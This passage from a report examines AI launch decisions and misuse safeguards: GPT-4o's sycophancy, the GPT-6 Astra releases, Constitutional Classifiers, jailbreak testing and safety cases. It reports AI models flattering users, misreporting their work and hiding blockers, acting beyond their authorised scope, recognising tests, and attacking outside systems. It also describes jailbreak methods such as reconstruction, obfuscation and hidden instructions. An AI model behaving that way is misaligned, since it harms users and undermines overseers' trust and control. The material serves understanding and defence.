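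By November, OpenAI had changed its procedures considerably. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research in sealed environments, use by employees, and release to the public. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next, and OpenAI has introduced safety cases and asks for more evidence of good behaviour during training. Determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which leaves the group's role in these reviews vague. OpenAI still rates new models as "High" or "Critical" under the Preparedness Framework, so the new procedures have so far supplemented the old thresholds.

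### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in April 2025, and OpenAI periodically adjusted its behaviour through further training. OpenAI released one such update over 24 and 25 April. Users soon complained that the chatbot had become sycophantic. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The fullest account of what went wrong is OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

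Before the launch, OpenAI had run its usual automated tests and an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group of users given the new version with those of people using the old one. Both sets of results looked good. Some of the expert testers who had talked to the model said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody identified the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but its launch process had no test for sycophancy.

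OpenAI therefore had to weigh favourable numbers against a vague unease among some of its testers. It relied on the numbers and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B tests were also poorly suited to detecting sycophancy. OpenAI had added a training signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and it believes this weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. People often like answers that agree with them, so A/B tests that measure whether users like a new version tend to favor the same flattery. Testing more users would only have made the company more confident in the wrong result.

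OpenAI watched the update for two days and by Sunday 27 April had concluded that the model was misbehaving. That night it quickly reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable.

The post-mortem promised several changes to the launch process:

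- OpenAI would treat problems of behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good.
- Some users would be able to volunteer for an "alpha" phase and give feedback before a general release.
- Spot checks and hands-on testing would carry more weight in the final decision.
- Staff would improve the automated tests and A/B tests, and would measure more closely whether models follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for their behaviour, which already discouraged sycophancy.
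- OpenAI would announce even small updates and describe their known limitations.

The Preparedness Framework would not have stopped the update, though OpenAI had issued the framework's second version nine days before the rollout began. The framework covers an update only if it might push a model past a threshold for severe harm that existing safeguards don't address. OpenAI had also just removed persuasion from the framework's main categories and left it to the Model Spec and other policies. A chatbot that encourages bad decisions can harm many people without coming close to the framework's definition of severe harm.

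### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had a written threshold for Critical cyber ability before it had the Astra model. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model's cyber ability is Critical if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help. It is also Critical if the model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

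On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent. It also promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model's abilities. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

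The framework's safeguard rules were much less complete than its definition of the Critical threshold. For a Critical model, OpenAI had committed to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. It had expected to update the framework before any model approached that threshold. When Astra did, the company specified new controls and paused only the work that fell short of them. This is arguably a reasonable reading of the rule, since the halt was meant to last only until the controls existed, and the company hadn't yet confirmed that Astra was Critical. But OpenAI wrote the new controls under pressure, while it was waiting to release the model they applied to.

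OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September. The evidence, summarised in *Path to Astra*, came from automated tests and from experts who worked with the model. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of known flaws, but OpenAI didn't fully trust that result and built a new test. It used 20 serious flaws, made public between June and August, in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a later comparison with similar flaws, Astra ran code of its choice in 31.5% of attempts, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

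In the experts' browser test, Astra got a web page to run commands on the computer. In a well-protected operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

This evidence shows a dangerous ability, but extending it from one browser and one operating system to "many" critical systems requires some judgement. OpenAI's framework allows for that judgement because the Safety Advisory Group considers all the evidence rather than only comparing a score with a pass mark. The company may have erred on the side of caution. Infobae reported that when the security firm Irregular tested the newer GPT-6.2 models in the autumn, none managed to attack a fully protected target or solve any of the 15 hardest challenges. However, "fully protected" may be a stricter standard than the framework's.

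The rating led to two groups of required fixes. The first aimed to stop people from using Astra to attack others, and included better refusals, filters and stricter treatment of risky accounts. The second aimed to stop Astra from taking unauthorised actions, and included monitoring that can stop a task. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development, including some training runs, while it built and tested these protections. It then judged that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which is the framework's standard for release and has no numerical threshold.

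OpenAI staged the 3 September release. Organisations in its Daybreak Access programme got access first, and paying ChatGPT customers and API developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to a wider group of defenders later. It warned other customers that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security.

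### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it would not. The *Wall Street Journal* first reported the decision, based partly on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, and Mint republished the report.

Jain named two areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor. One was honesty about its own work, since it didn't always tell users correctly what it had or hadn't done. The other was what OpenAI calls scope authorization, which means staying within the task and asking before going beyond it. The model sometimes went ahead without permission and used outside tools or services even when this might be unsafe. For example, if a shop asks an agent with this fault to reorder stock and the company card fails, the agent might find a colleague's saved card and use that.

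The faults are related to abilities customers want. The new model was better at finishing hard tasks without help and gave up less easily, which OpenAI describes as less "laziness". Jain said in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that there is a trade-off between staying within scope and continuing when a task meets resistance. Users find it tiresome when an agent asks about every step, but it is dangerous for an agent never to ask. A company that measured only completed tasks would have seen GPT-6.1 Astra as progress, much as the A/B tests had favoured the sycophantic GPT-4o.

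OpenAI could have added limits, as it had for GPT-6 Astra. Cyber requests can often be recognised and restricted to approved customers, but an agent may exceed its instructions or misreport its work in almost any task. The company chose instead to work on safer successors. It gave up a launch around its annual developer conference, which began the next day and where it had often presented new models. Customers missed an upgrade, but GPT-6 Astra remained on sale.

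### What made the decisions different

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy in 2025, so the testers had no evidence to support their unease. For GPT-6 Astra, it had defined the dangerous ability well in advance but not the safeguards that would make a release acceptable. For GPT-6.1 Astra, it had tests of honesty and scope, a previous model to compare with, and an internal standard that the new model didn't meet. Jain's public statements gave no scores, and outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI had set the standard before seeing the results.

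The cancellation fits OpenAI's promise after GPT-4o to let behavioural problems block a launch. It is weaker evidence that a qualitative warning alone can block one, because OpenAI's researchers raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, but the model had also done badly in alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as people intend. The harder case would be a model that scores well but that experienced testers distrust. OpenAI has since made passing one kind of test a formal requirement. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), employees could use Astra internally only after it had passed an alignment evaluation.

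The next release makes OpenAI's standard harder to interpret. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the company launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after the cancellation. The new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it described its work, which OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls "blocker deception". This resembles one of the two faults that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra may well have been much better than the cancelled model, since it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra in most alignment tests. OpenAI also tightened the model's refusals after early tests showed that it resisted jailbreaks less well, and promised to investigate the omissions. But without figures for GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody outside the company can check whether it applied the same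 standard to both models.

The blogger thezvi also objects, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that equal scores may hide worse behaviour in the newer model, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. If so, comparison with the previous model becomes a less reliable basis for launch decisions with each new generation. OpenAI relied on that comparison when it rejected GPT-6.1 Astra.

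Outsiders had very different opportunities to check the three decisions. The most effective scrutiny of GPT-4o came from the public, but only after the launch. Outside testers examined GPT-6 Astra briefly before its launch, and OpenAI published their main results in the system card, but OpenAI's framework treats outside opinions as only one part of the evidence. The published case against GPT-6.1 Astra is based on OpenAI's internal tests.

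The companies' own accounts are the main source for such decisions, and all three here come from OpenAI. Its post-mortem on GPT-4o is the most convincing because OpenAI admits an error and explains how it happened. Its accounts of the two Astra decisions present it as careful, which may be accurate but also serves its interests. The account of the cancellation has more support than a statement of good intentions would, because OpenAI gave up a planned launch in a close race with Anthropic.

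## Building a fix and testing whether it works

After a company decides which problems it must fix before launch, engineers have to choose where to make each repair. To stop the shop's chatbot from giving out addresses, they could train the model to refuse such requests, add a classifier that checks its replies, make customers log in, or disconnect the chatbot from the address records. These repairs differ in how long they take, whom they inconvenience and how they fail.

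### Kinds of fix

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes the fixes that its member companies use or study against the most severe risks, such as help with biological weapons. The table adapts the paper's categories. The Forum gives few timings, so the speeds in the table are rough comparisons based on the work each fix involves.

| Kind of fix | Speed | How long it lasts | Cost to users | Does it travel with the model? |
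|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter the training data | Slow, because it usually means training a new model | Long, unless someone supplies the missing knowledge | The model also knows less about legitimate science | Yes |
| Train the model to refuse | Moderate, because engineers must retrain and retest the model | Until someone finds a new jailbreak or retrains the model | Some refusals of legitimate requests | Yes |
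| Add a classifier | Fast for a simple one, slower for a specially trained one | Until attackers find a way around it | Some wrongly blocked requests and delays | No |
| Limit accounts or features | Fast, if the developer can already tell users apart | As long as the developer enforces the limits | Identity checks and missing features | No |
| Change the product | Anything from an afternoon to a redesign | As long as the product keeps the new design | Some functions disappear or need approval | No |

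Filtering removes dangerous material before the model can learn from it, but much of that material also has good uses. Knowledge of pathogens, for example, helps people make vaccines. A model may also piece together a dangerous method from harmless sources, or a user may paste the missing information into a prompt. Researchers are trying to make trained models "unlearn" particular subjects, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that a little further training may restore the knowledge.

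Refusal training leaves the knowledge in place and teaches the model not to share it. Anyone who can retrain the model can quickly undo that training, sometimes with only a few dozen harmful examples. Developers who patch one jailbreak after another may also end up with a model that refuses to answer ordinary medical questions.

The quickest classifier to build is an ordinary language model instructed to judge whether a text is harmful. It is expensive to run on every request, and an attacker may evade it by spreading a task over several accounts. A specially trained classifier takes longer to develop but usually costs less to run. The cheapest kind is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal calculations. Engineers generally have to retrain a probe for each new version of the model, though this can be quick.

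Developers can restrict a risky ability to the accounts of people they have checked, such as medical researchers. They can also change the product to limit what the model can do. For example, they can run the model in a sandbox, an environment cut off from sensitive systems, or require a person's approval before it runs code. Microsoft made this kind of fix when it isolated the video application's faulty component from the network.

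Product changes can work even when the model misbehaves. For example, a chatbot without access to addresses can't leak them, however it is prompted. But product changes can't remove what the model learned about chemistry during training, so developers rely on refusals, classifiers and account limits to stop people from using that knowledge to make weapons.

### Rounds of attack and repair

Engineers rarely get a fix right the first time. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues, 2024) describes the "break-fix" cycle Microsoft used on its Phi-3 language models, in which a red team attacks the model, others fix the problems it finds, and the red team attacks again. In each round, staff assembled new training examples, trained the model to prefer safe answers to harmful ones, ran safety benchmarks and looked for remaining weaknesses by hand. The cycle significantly reduced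 the models' harmful output in a range of scenarios. Haider and colleagues add that the models still had the basic limitations of other language models, and that some products would need further protections.

One reason to repeat the attack is that a fix can cause new problems. After engineers train the shop's chatbot to keep addresses private, it might refuse to tell a customer where the shop is, or refuse to read out an address but still confirm one a stranger has guessed. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* suggests having attackers and defenders work together continuously, which security specialists call purple teaming, because this may make the system harder to attack than a single round of red teaming would.

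The cycle of fixing and testing has no natural end. *Lessons From Red Teaming* cites research showing that if a language model has any chance of giving a certain answer, some long enough prompt will make it give that answer. The company can therefore only try to make such a prompt impractical to find.

Each round needs three sets of tests. Repeating the original attacks shows whether the fix works on the reported problem. Unfamiliar attacks show whether it works more widely, since a model trained on 500 known jailbreaks may have learned to recognise only those 500. Ordinary requests show how much the fix gets in the way of honest users.

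Testing each safeguard separately makes it easier to locate a weakness, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, but it can miss faults in the connections between components. Anthropic found such a fault while testing a classifier that was supposed to cut off harmful answers. The classifier flagged the content in one tester's attempt, but the software around it still sent the user up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words). This made it seem that the tester had beaten the classifier completely.

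### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The test that uncovered this fault comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), one of the most detailed public accounts of a safeguard's development. The paper describes an attempt to stop universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get a model to answer nearly any forbidden question in a subject. Such a jailbreak is especially useful to a novice, who needs reliable help with many steps and can't tell when an answer is wrong.

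Anthropic's researchers built the classifiers in four steps:

1. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted subjects. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, while helping someone acquire restricted chemicals isn't.
2. They had a model without refusal training write requests and answers on all of these subjects.
3. They used software to translate and rephrase the examples and disguise them with known jailbreak methods, and had a model invent further attacks.
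4. They trained one classifier to check what users send and another to check what the model answers.

The output classifier estimates after every token how likely the whole answer is to be harmful, and stops the answer if the estimate gets too high. This lets users see an answer as the model writes it. To cover a new danger, the researchers can add it to the constitution and generate new examples, which is faster than collecting them by hand.

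The paper's two best-known results come from different systems. In the human test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports answered all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, so the company could not have used it in a real product.

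The researchers then built a more practical version focused on chemical weapons and tested it with automated attacks. The classifiers cut the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86% to under 5%. The attacks included 5,681 that used techniques the researchers had kept out of the training data, so the result is good evidence that the classifiers had learned to block more than the techniques they were trained on. But people had not spent 3,000 hours trying to break this version, as they had with the earlier one. The classifiers also increased refusals of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computing needed to answer requests.

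Sharma and colleagues partly address this gap with a third system, which used the improved method and covered the wider range of weapons. It stopped more of a sample of the human testers' attacks than the prototype did, while refusing only about 1.74% of real traffic. The comparison is biased towards the third system because the testers had designed their attacks to beat the prototype.

The refusal figure is also less certain than its two decimal places suggest, because the researchers measured it on 5,000 conversations, where 0.38 percentage points is about 19 extra refusals. Refusals rose more among harmless chemistry questions, so a chemistry teacher would probably notice the safeguard more than the average implies.

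Another experiment compared the layers of protection on a random tenth of the human testers' prompts:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and an input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Refusal training stopped few of these attacks, probably because many testers had reworded their questions until they looked innocent. The rewording often made the answers less useful too, which would explain why even the unprotected model gave harmful answers to only 16% of the attacks.

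The scoring also had weaknesses. A language model compared each answer with a list of facts that a harmful answer would contain, and some testers scored well by getting very long answers that mentioned many of those facts. The results may therefore overstate how much dangerous help the testers got. On the other hand, Anthropic paid for any answer with half the detail of an unprotected one, so testers had little reason to look for stronger attacks.

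The researchers argue that partial success is much less dangerous when a task has many steps. They assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, the success rate of their best tester. The chance of ten detailed answers in a row is then:

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006, or 0.6%

They call their model illustrative, and it assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard. In practice, a jailbreak that works on one step may well work on the next, and an attacker might find the missing steps in a library.

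### The 2026 version

Anthropic's next system had to be cheaper to run as well as harder to beat. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first attacked the older design and found two classes of weakness. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a forbidden request through harmless material and has the model reassemble them. In an obfuscation attack, the model disguises its answer so that it looks harmless to anyone who hasn't seen the question. Both attacks exploit the use of separate classifiers for inputs and outputs, because the output classifier never sees the request.

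These attacks also make the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. An attacker who gets past the classifiers may therefore receive worse advice. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests somebody could find an attack that reduces the model's capability less.

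The solution was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. This made the safeguard use 50% more computation, so the developers added a smaller classifier that checks everything and sends only suspicious exchanges, about 10% of the total, to the larger one. In the final version, a linear probe does the first check.

A probe takes little computation because it reuses activations, the thousands of intermediate numbers a model produces as it processes a text. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training and adds up the results. For Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's models, this takes about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

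Training the probe was harder because the researchers had labelled only whole exchanges as harmful or harmless. If a conversation begins with ordinary chemistry and turns to weapons, a simple training method would lead the probe to rate the ordinary part as harmful too. The researchers therefore focused training on the passages that the probe rated most harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word couldn't get a whole answer flagged.

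When the probe's score is high enough, the larger classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the probe's and the classifier's scores works better than using either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes, while two ordinary classifiers are more likely to miss the same attack. The table compares the four designs. A "serious flaw" is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer.

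| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious flaws found | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

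The clearest result is the saving in compute. The new classifiers use 3.5% as much compute as the older ones. If the older classifiers still added about 24% to the compute needed to run the model, as in the 2025 paper, the new ones would add less than 1%.

The final version's refusal rate of 0.05% is about a third lower than the 0.073% Cunningham and colleagues measured when they rebuilt the older design. They contrast it with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, which makes the improvement look larger. The final version also refuses slightly more than the two intermediate ones. The 0.05% figure comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026, so it is better evidence than a sample of 5,000 conversations.

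Testers found one flaw in the final version in 198,000 attempts, over about 1,736 hours of work, but this result is not enough to prove that the version is harder to break. At the older design's rate, they would have found 3.7 flaws on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The evidence that exchange classifiers help is stronger for the three newer designs combined. Testers found eight flaws in them in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the older rate. This comparison is also imperfect, because the questions and rewards changed between rounds.

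The choice of testers matters too. Nobody in the paid programme found one attack that could get the third design to answer all eight questions. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, though they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a refusal rate of 0.05% may be much higher than the share of requests that are harmful. Suppose a product receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Each day, it would catch about 95 harmful requests and wrongly flag about 10,000 harmless ones.

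Correct flags: 100 × 0.95 = 95

False flags: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Share of flags that are correct: 95 ÷ (95 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%

Fewer than one flag in 100 is correct, although the classifier labels 99.9% of all requests correctly. When a classifier's target is very rare, even a small error rate on ordinary cases produces far more false alarms than correct flags, which is known as the base-rate problem. The next table shows how different improvements would affect this classifier's results.

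| Change to the classifier | Correct flags | False flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| It catches every harmful request | 100 | 10,000 | 1.0% |
| It wrongly flags 0.01% instead of 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| A second check keeps 95% of correct flags and clears 99% of false ones | 90 | 100 | 47% |

Catching the last five harmful requests could prevent a disaster, but it hardly changes the share of flags that are correct. A second check raises that share much more, so a design like Anthropic's can use a first stage that flags requests readily. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the complete system refused 0.05%. The 47% figure is optimistic because it assumes that the second check doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes.

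Developers can also focus on groups where harmful requests are more common. Suppose that half of the 100 harmful requests come from a few suspicious accounts that send 10,000 requests in total. The original classifier would raise about 48 correct flags and 10 false ones on those accounts, so 83% of the flags would be correct. Stricter rules for such accounts stop more harm for each honest user they inconvenience than the same rules would if applied to everyone.

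The response to a flag should depend on how likely the flag is to be correct. If the product blocks every flagged request, it turns away 10,000 legitimate requests a day. If people review flags first, they have to read every flagged request. Banning an account after one flag would be especially unfair. If errors were random, a customer who makes 100 harmless requests a month would have a 9.5% chance of at least one false flag that month. Errors probably aren't random, since a chemist's ordinary questions look more suspicious than a novelist's. The Frontier Model Forum describes graduated responses, which include blocking or changing an answer, ending a session, asking a person to review it and, in severe cases, contacting the police.

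OpenAI chose a milder response for GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, but also hindered legitimate users. Those users could easily send the same request to a less capable model. The tenfold increase is hard to interpret without a false-positive rate, because it could come from blocking more attackers or more ordinary programmers.

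### OpenAI's tests of Astra's safeguards

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI put more effort into getting the model itself to refuse disallowed requests. Two days before the launch, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of these requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also ran regression tests with jailbreaks from earlier rounds and used its newest automated attackers to look for others.

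Regression tests are necessary because a new model doesn't automatically keep its predecessor's resistance to attacks, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.2. But repeating old attacks can only show whether known vulnerabilities are still fixed.

The comparison with Sol probably exaggerates Astra's advantage. OpenAI explains in Astra's system card that it built its fixed set of jailbreak prompts by having automated attackers target earlier GPT models, so those models are expected to score lower. As an extreme example, suppose that two models each fail against 10% of attacks, independently of each other. Testers try 1,000 attacks on the older model and keep the 100 that work. On this set, the older model scores 0% and the newer one about 90%, even though neither is safer. OpenAI's selection was evidently less extreme, since Sol still refused 59% in the cyber tests.

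To avoid overestimating Astra's improvement, OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed sets from an attacker that it hadn't used to train the model. This makes it less likely that Astra had merely learned to recognise one attacker's style. Astra also did better than earlier models against other unfamiliar attackers that adjusted their approach during a conversation. These results are good evidence of a real improvement, but its size remains uncertain.

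A test set that a developer chose itself also can't show how often real attacks succeed. Criminals may use methods that OpenAI didn't include, and the score counts minor and severe failures equally. The complete product should do better than 91.5%, because OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests attack the model without the classifiers that protect it in production. A legitimate security researcher might still find the product worse to use, because a refusal score doesn't measure wrongful refusals.

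Outside testers' results show how much the choice of test matters. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company built a test from the hardest tasks in the same hacking evaluation to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its assigned task. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But in one set of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated exercises, Astra attacked outside systems 12% of the time. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

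Something similar happened with malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. In OpenAI's own automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. Gray Swan's estimate of the attack success rate was much higher, at 8.5%, partly because it gave the attacker 15 attempts. But at OpenAI's failure rate of 0.21%, the chance that at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed is only about 3%, so Gray Swan probably used harder attacks or scenarios.

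OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk, and its monitoring uses more context for those users. This puts the strictest limits where harmful requests are probably most common. But this approach depends on identifying the right accounts, and an attacker with a new or stolen account may look like any other user.

### Testing by outsiders

Independent testers can try attacks that the developer didn't think of. In its 2025 principles for evaluating misuse safeguards, the UK AI Security Institute asks developers to state what their safeguards must achieve, collect evidence that they achieve it, and plan how to reassess them after launch. For the shop's chatbot, the stated requirement might be that a skilled stranger needs more than 20 hours to get an address out of it.

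Outside testers can devise attacks of their own, as the institute did when it tested GPT-5.5. Its experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including requests in long tasks where the model acted as an agent, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then said it had repaired this weakness, but the institute couldn't properly test the configuration with the repair.

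Anthropic has given government testers more chances to repeat their tests. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a year of tests by the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both attacked several versions of Constitutional Classifiers before and after launch. They found the classifiers vulnerable to several kinds of attack, including misleading hidden instructions, encoded requests, and harmful text split into innocent-looking pieces. They also built software that improved a weak jailbreak step by step until it became an effective universal one.

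Most of these findings led to patches or better detection. But Anthropic redesigned the safeguard after one universal jailbreak hid harmful conversations in a form the classifiers didn't recognise. A patch would have stopped that jailbreak but not others of the same class. A redesign is hard to fit in just before a launch, which is another reason to give outsiders early access.

Anthropic gave the testers much more information than an ordinary attacker would have. They received models with no protection, some protection and full protection, along with descriptions of the safeguards and of known weaknesses. They could also see the classifiers' scores, so they could tell whether a failed attack had come close. At critical times they talked to Anthropic's engineers every day. The Frontier Model Forum reports that many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect attackers to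 have. If well-informed experts need weeks to break a safeguard, most criminals will probably need longer.

Anthropic also pays members of the public to report jailbreaks. It finds that public programmes produce many varied reports, while specialist teams are better at finding complex weaknesses. Consistent with this, only the experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks against the third classifier design.

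Anthropic doesn't say in its account how many weaknesses the institutes found or how long the repairs held. The arrangement was also voluntary, so the company could have limited or ended the testers' access. Still, the account is more persuasive than a claim that outsiders found nothing, because it includes the classes of attack that worked and the redesign that followed.

### Making the case that a safeguard is good enough

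Even after thorough testing, developers still have to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They can try to do this with a safety case, which breaks a broad claim, such as "releasing this model won't noticeably increase the risk of a biological attack", into smaller claims that people can test. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two forms. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't do enough to help an attacker. Once the model is capable enough to help, the developer needs a control case, which is an argument that the safeguards keep the risk low.

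*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), by Clymer and colleagues, works through a control case for an imaginary developer. The argument has four steps:

1. Red teamers attack the safeguards, and the developer estimates how much effort it takes to get past them.
2. The developer puts this estimate into a mathematical model of how many would-be attackers would persist and how much the AI would help them.
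3. It compares the resulting risk with a limit set in advance.
4. After launch, it keeps updating the estimate and strengthens the safeguards before the risk passes the limit.

This turns a result such as "testers needed 30 hours" into an estimate of harm, which is what the people deciding on a launch need. It also shows them which assumptions they are relying on, some of which are weak. Paid testers may be less skilled or less patient than a determined attacker. Nobody has good data on how many people would attempt a rare and terrible crime, so the developer has to ask experts to guess. The calculation may also treat attackers as if each had to break the safeguards alone.

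The last assumption can greatly change the answer. Suppose that 200 people a year want the model's help with an attack, that finding a jailbreak takes 30 hours, and that only ten of them would spend that long. If they all work alone, the safeguards stop the other 190. But if one of the ten publishes the jailbreak, anybody can use it until the developer notices and fixes the vulnerability. With attempts spread evenly over the year, about 17 people would try before the fix if it took one month, and 50 if it took three.

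*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* allows one month for this reaction but calls the figure an arbitrary placeholder. A real developer would have to replace it with a cautious estimate of its own reaction time. The developer could practise by having a tester release a jailbreak internally and timing how long staff take to detect and block it.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests varying such assumptions one at a time to see which affect the estimated risk most. If doubling the reaction time changes the estimate more than doubling the number of attackers, the developer should probably spend its next month on monitoring rather than another classifier. The Forum says some companies have begun to document their safeguards in this way. Anthropic's report on the Claude 4 models, for example, explains why the company considered the remaining risk low and lists the operating requirements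 that its safeguards must continue to meet.

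## Applying a fix to every product and route of access

A safety case describes the product that the red team tested. People can usually access the same model in other ways too, and a safeguard that works well in the tested product may be missing there.

A fix made by retraining applies wherever the new version of the model runs, but products switch to that version at different times and some customers stay on the old one. Engineers have to connect a classifier to each route, and an account limit works only on routes that share a login system.

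Suppose the shop adds a filter to its website chatbot that blocks any reply containing a customer's address. The shop also has a telephone assistant, which another firm built on the same model and connected to the same order records. The filter doesn't cover the telephone assistant, so a caller who claims to be a courier can still get an address, even though the chatbot passes all of the web team's tests.

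Developers also leave safeguards out on purpose. In November 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model as two products, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that Fable is broadly available and blocks high-risk hacking tasks and most biology research. Organisations can apply for access to Mythos, which has looser safeguards. When Fable blocks a request, Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 answers instead. A new jailbreak might therefore need a fix on the main model and both substitutes.

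### The routes and who controls them

The table lists the usual routes. Contracts and technical arrangements vary, so the last two columns describe typical cases.

| Route of access | Who can install a fix | What usually prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | The developer, on its own servers | Little, though the website and the phone app may send requests by different paths |
| API | The developer on its servers, and the customer in its own product | Customers dislike blocked requests, and the developer can't see what their software does with an answer |
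| Cloud reseller | The developer, the reseller or both, depending on the contract | The reseller may have its own servers, release dates and customer accounts |
| Agent product | The company that makes the agent | A filter for chat doesn't check actions, and nobody may be present to approve them |
| Customised model | The developer, if the customised copy runs on its servers | Further training can weaken refusals, and each copy needs its own tests |
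| Older model | The developer | Retraining it is expensive and may break customers' software |
| Open weights | Whoever runs the copy | The developer can't change or recall a copy that somebody has downloaded |
| Internal use | The developer | Researchers need models without safeguards, and use new ones before the launch checks |
| Contractors | The developer, sometimes with the firm that employs them | Their work may require harmful prompts, and the developer may treat their platform as internal |
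| Outside evaluators | The developer for the model, the evaluator for the test environment | Capability tests need safeguards off, and each side may expect the other to watch for trouble |

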